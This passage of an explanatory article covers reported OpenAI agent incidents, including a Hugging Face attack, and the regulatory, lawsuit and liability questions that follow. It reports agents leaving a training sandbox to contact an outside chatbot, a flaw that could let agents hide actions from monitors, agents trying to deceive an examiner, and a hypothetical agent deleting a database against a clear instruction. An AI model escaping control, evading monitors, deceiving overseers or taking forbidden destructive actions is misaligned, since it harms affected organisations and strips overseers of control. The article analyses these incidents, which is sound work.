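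OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 18 August 2026). It also announced new rules for keeping control of models in training. In its August account of the attack, OpenAI called for safeguards "that operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves."

On 20 September an OpenAI agent left its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before staff intervened, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October.

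OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Such notices are useful because victims often don't know about the activity, as Anthropic found when it contacted victims in its own cases.

Outsiders have verified little of this. OpenAI itself supplied the length of the pauses, the number of notices and the main conclusion of its escape tests. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes that conclusion, which is that agents had no trivial route to the internet that would also hide their activity from OpenAI's monitors.

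METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but on 22 October the two organisations said they had not verified the fixes.

In a September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, though the company had not yet done so when he published it. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and study how it trains its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. With that access, they could investigate whether training had taught a model to break out, a question that OpenAI's agreement with METR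 and Redwood excluded in August.

The White House accord of 29 September is also a voluntary promise, so a company that ignored it would face no penalty under the accord itself. Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it with President Trump. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a statement of principles that commits the companies to "robust internal controls". The Associated Press reported at the time that it also covers an external auditor and a board committee.

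### Who has to report an incident

Some reporting is compulsory. The main rules place duties on different organisations, and several could apply to the same event:

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Developers of the largest AI models | "Critical safety incidents", to the state's emergency services office | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
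| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; a code of practice sets 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| EU's NIS2 directive | Larger organisations in sectors such as energy, health and transport | Significant cybersecurity incidents, to national authorities | An early warning in 24 hours, a fuller notice in 72 |
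| EU's General Data Protection Regulation | Any organisation responsible for personal data | Breaches that may put people's rights at risk | 72 hours |

The Hugging Face attack may not have met California's definition of a critical safety incident, at least as the law stood when it took effect in January 2026. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but the deception must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's agents tried to deceive an examiner that didn't exist, and lawyers could dispute whether that qualifies.

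The EU's code explicitly lists cyberattacks, so it fits the attack better. But the AI Act mainly regulates models on the European market, and most of the attacking agents ran on the unreleased research model. The case for a duty to report is stronger because a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

A small clinic would usually fall outside NIS2, but data protection law would still apply. Losing personal data counts as a breach even if nobody steals it. If an agent deleted an EU clinic's appointment book, the manager might have 72 hours to report it. British law sets the same deadline.

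California keeps the reports it receives out of its public records and plans to publish anonymous summaries from 2027.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both much older than AI. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it develops and tests models, and that it let agents into other organisations' systems without permission. Public nuisance covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

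Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The warnings of May and June support his claim. According to the complaint, as reported in Clubic's *OpenAI aurait perdu le contrôle de ses agents IA*, OpenAI monitored the reasoning of models its employees used in real time, but not that of agents in training. The complaint also says OpenAI admitted that the safeguards it had removed for the tests could have limited the attack.

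OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that California seemed to be singling out the company for a problem that all the major laboratories have found (NPR, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Anthropic and Meta have disclosed break-ins by their own systems. But the argument could also hurt OpenAI, because a risk that every laboratory knows about is easier to foresee. Pusateri also told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting misaligned agents (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)).

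According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which is the complaint's most quoted figure. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these are incidents the company reported itself, not confirmed attacks. OpenAI had made only 27 of these incidents public when California sued. The figure is hard to compare with the 100 organisations that OpenAI notified, because one incident can affect several organisations and other incidents may never leave OpenAI's systems.

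The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has cooperated. OpenAI says it has briefed Bonta's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the one involving Hugging Face. California says the company answered its subpoenas of 30 September with a 14-page letter and no documents, then sent some already public papers and some redacted correspondence.

California wants the court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from unlawful conduct. It also seeks a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be only $400,000. But courts can count violations in other ways. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing, based on roughly 240,000 violations at $1,250 each.

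Public nuisance claims have a mixed record in California. A court held three companies liable in 2017 for promoting lead paint in homes, but a judge rejected a case against opioid makers in 2021 because the link between their marketing and the harm was too weak. In this case it is clear whose agents broke in, but the claim is weakest on harm to the public, because the complaint relies heavily on possible attacks on power grids, hospitals and banks. No court had ruled on either claim by late November.

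In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), Stanford law professor Daniel Ho said the case could also produce a fuller account of what happened, because each side can demand evidence from the other. A settlement before trial could prevent that.

A non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's computer crime law. It wants a court order rather than damages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the group must first show that the attack injured it, and it cites the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing people about the incident. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

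The non-profit's case draws on a California law in force since January 2026. The law bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm, or that somebody else was partly to blame.

### When several parties share the blame

Suppose the dental clinic is in California and its agent deletes the database of the company that hosts its bookings. The company loses $100,000 and sues the clinic and the agent's developer for negligence. The court divides the fault like this (the percentages are invented):

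- The clinic is 40% at fault, because it gave the agent an administrator's login.
- The developer is 35% at fault, because it sold an agent that ignored a clear instruction not to delete anything.
- The booking company is 25% at fault, because it kept its only backup on the same server.

The booking company bears $25,000 of its own loss. Under California's rules for economic losses, it can collect the other $75,000 from either the clinic or the developer, whichever is easier. If the clinic pays, it can then ask the developer for $35,000. But software contracts often limit the seller's liability to what the customer paid in the past year. If the clinic paid the developer $2,400 in that year, it might recover only that amount and bear $72,600 of the loss, even though it was 40% at fault.

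The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 led to a dispute over liability. Delta Air Lines put its losses at more than $500 million and sued. CrowdStrike blamed Delta's systems for the slow recovery and said their contract limited its liability to single-digit millions. In 2025 a judge in Georgia let most of Delta's case continue, including a claim of gross negligence, to which such limits often don't apply.

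People without a contract may have even less chance of recovering their losses. American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, so other clinics that lost a day's income when the booking system failed might get nothing. An outsider who hijacked the agent is liable too, but the victims would have to find him before they could collect any money from him.

A business usually can't avoid responsibility to its customers by blaming its software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The chatbot only answered questions, but the same reasoning would apply at least as strongly to an agent that a business allows to act on its behalf.

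A new EU product liability directive covers products sold after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective software, including AI, without proof of negligence, and a victim can claim the full amount from any one of several liable companies. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury, property damage and the loss of private data. Someone whose agent deleted their family photos could claim, but a clinic that lost its appointment book could not, and nobody could use the directive to recover money stolen from a bank account. The directive also exempts free software supplied outside any commercial activity, so some users of open-source agents may have nobody to sue.

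Insurance may not cover the remaining loss, because since January 2026 American insurers have been able to add standard wording to business liability policies that excludes harm from generative AI. A clinic that gives an agent its bank login should check its policy for that clause. It should also keep its own copy of the agent's logs, because the developer it needs to sue may otherwise hold the main record of who was at fault.
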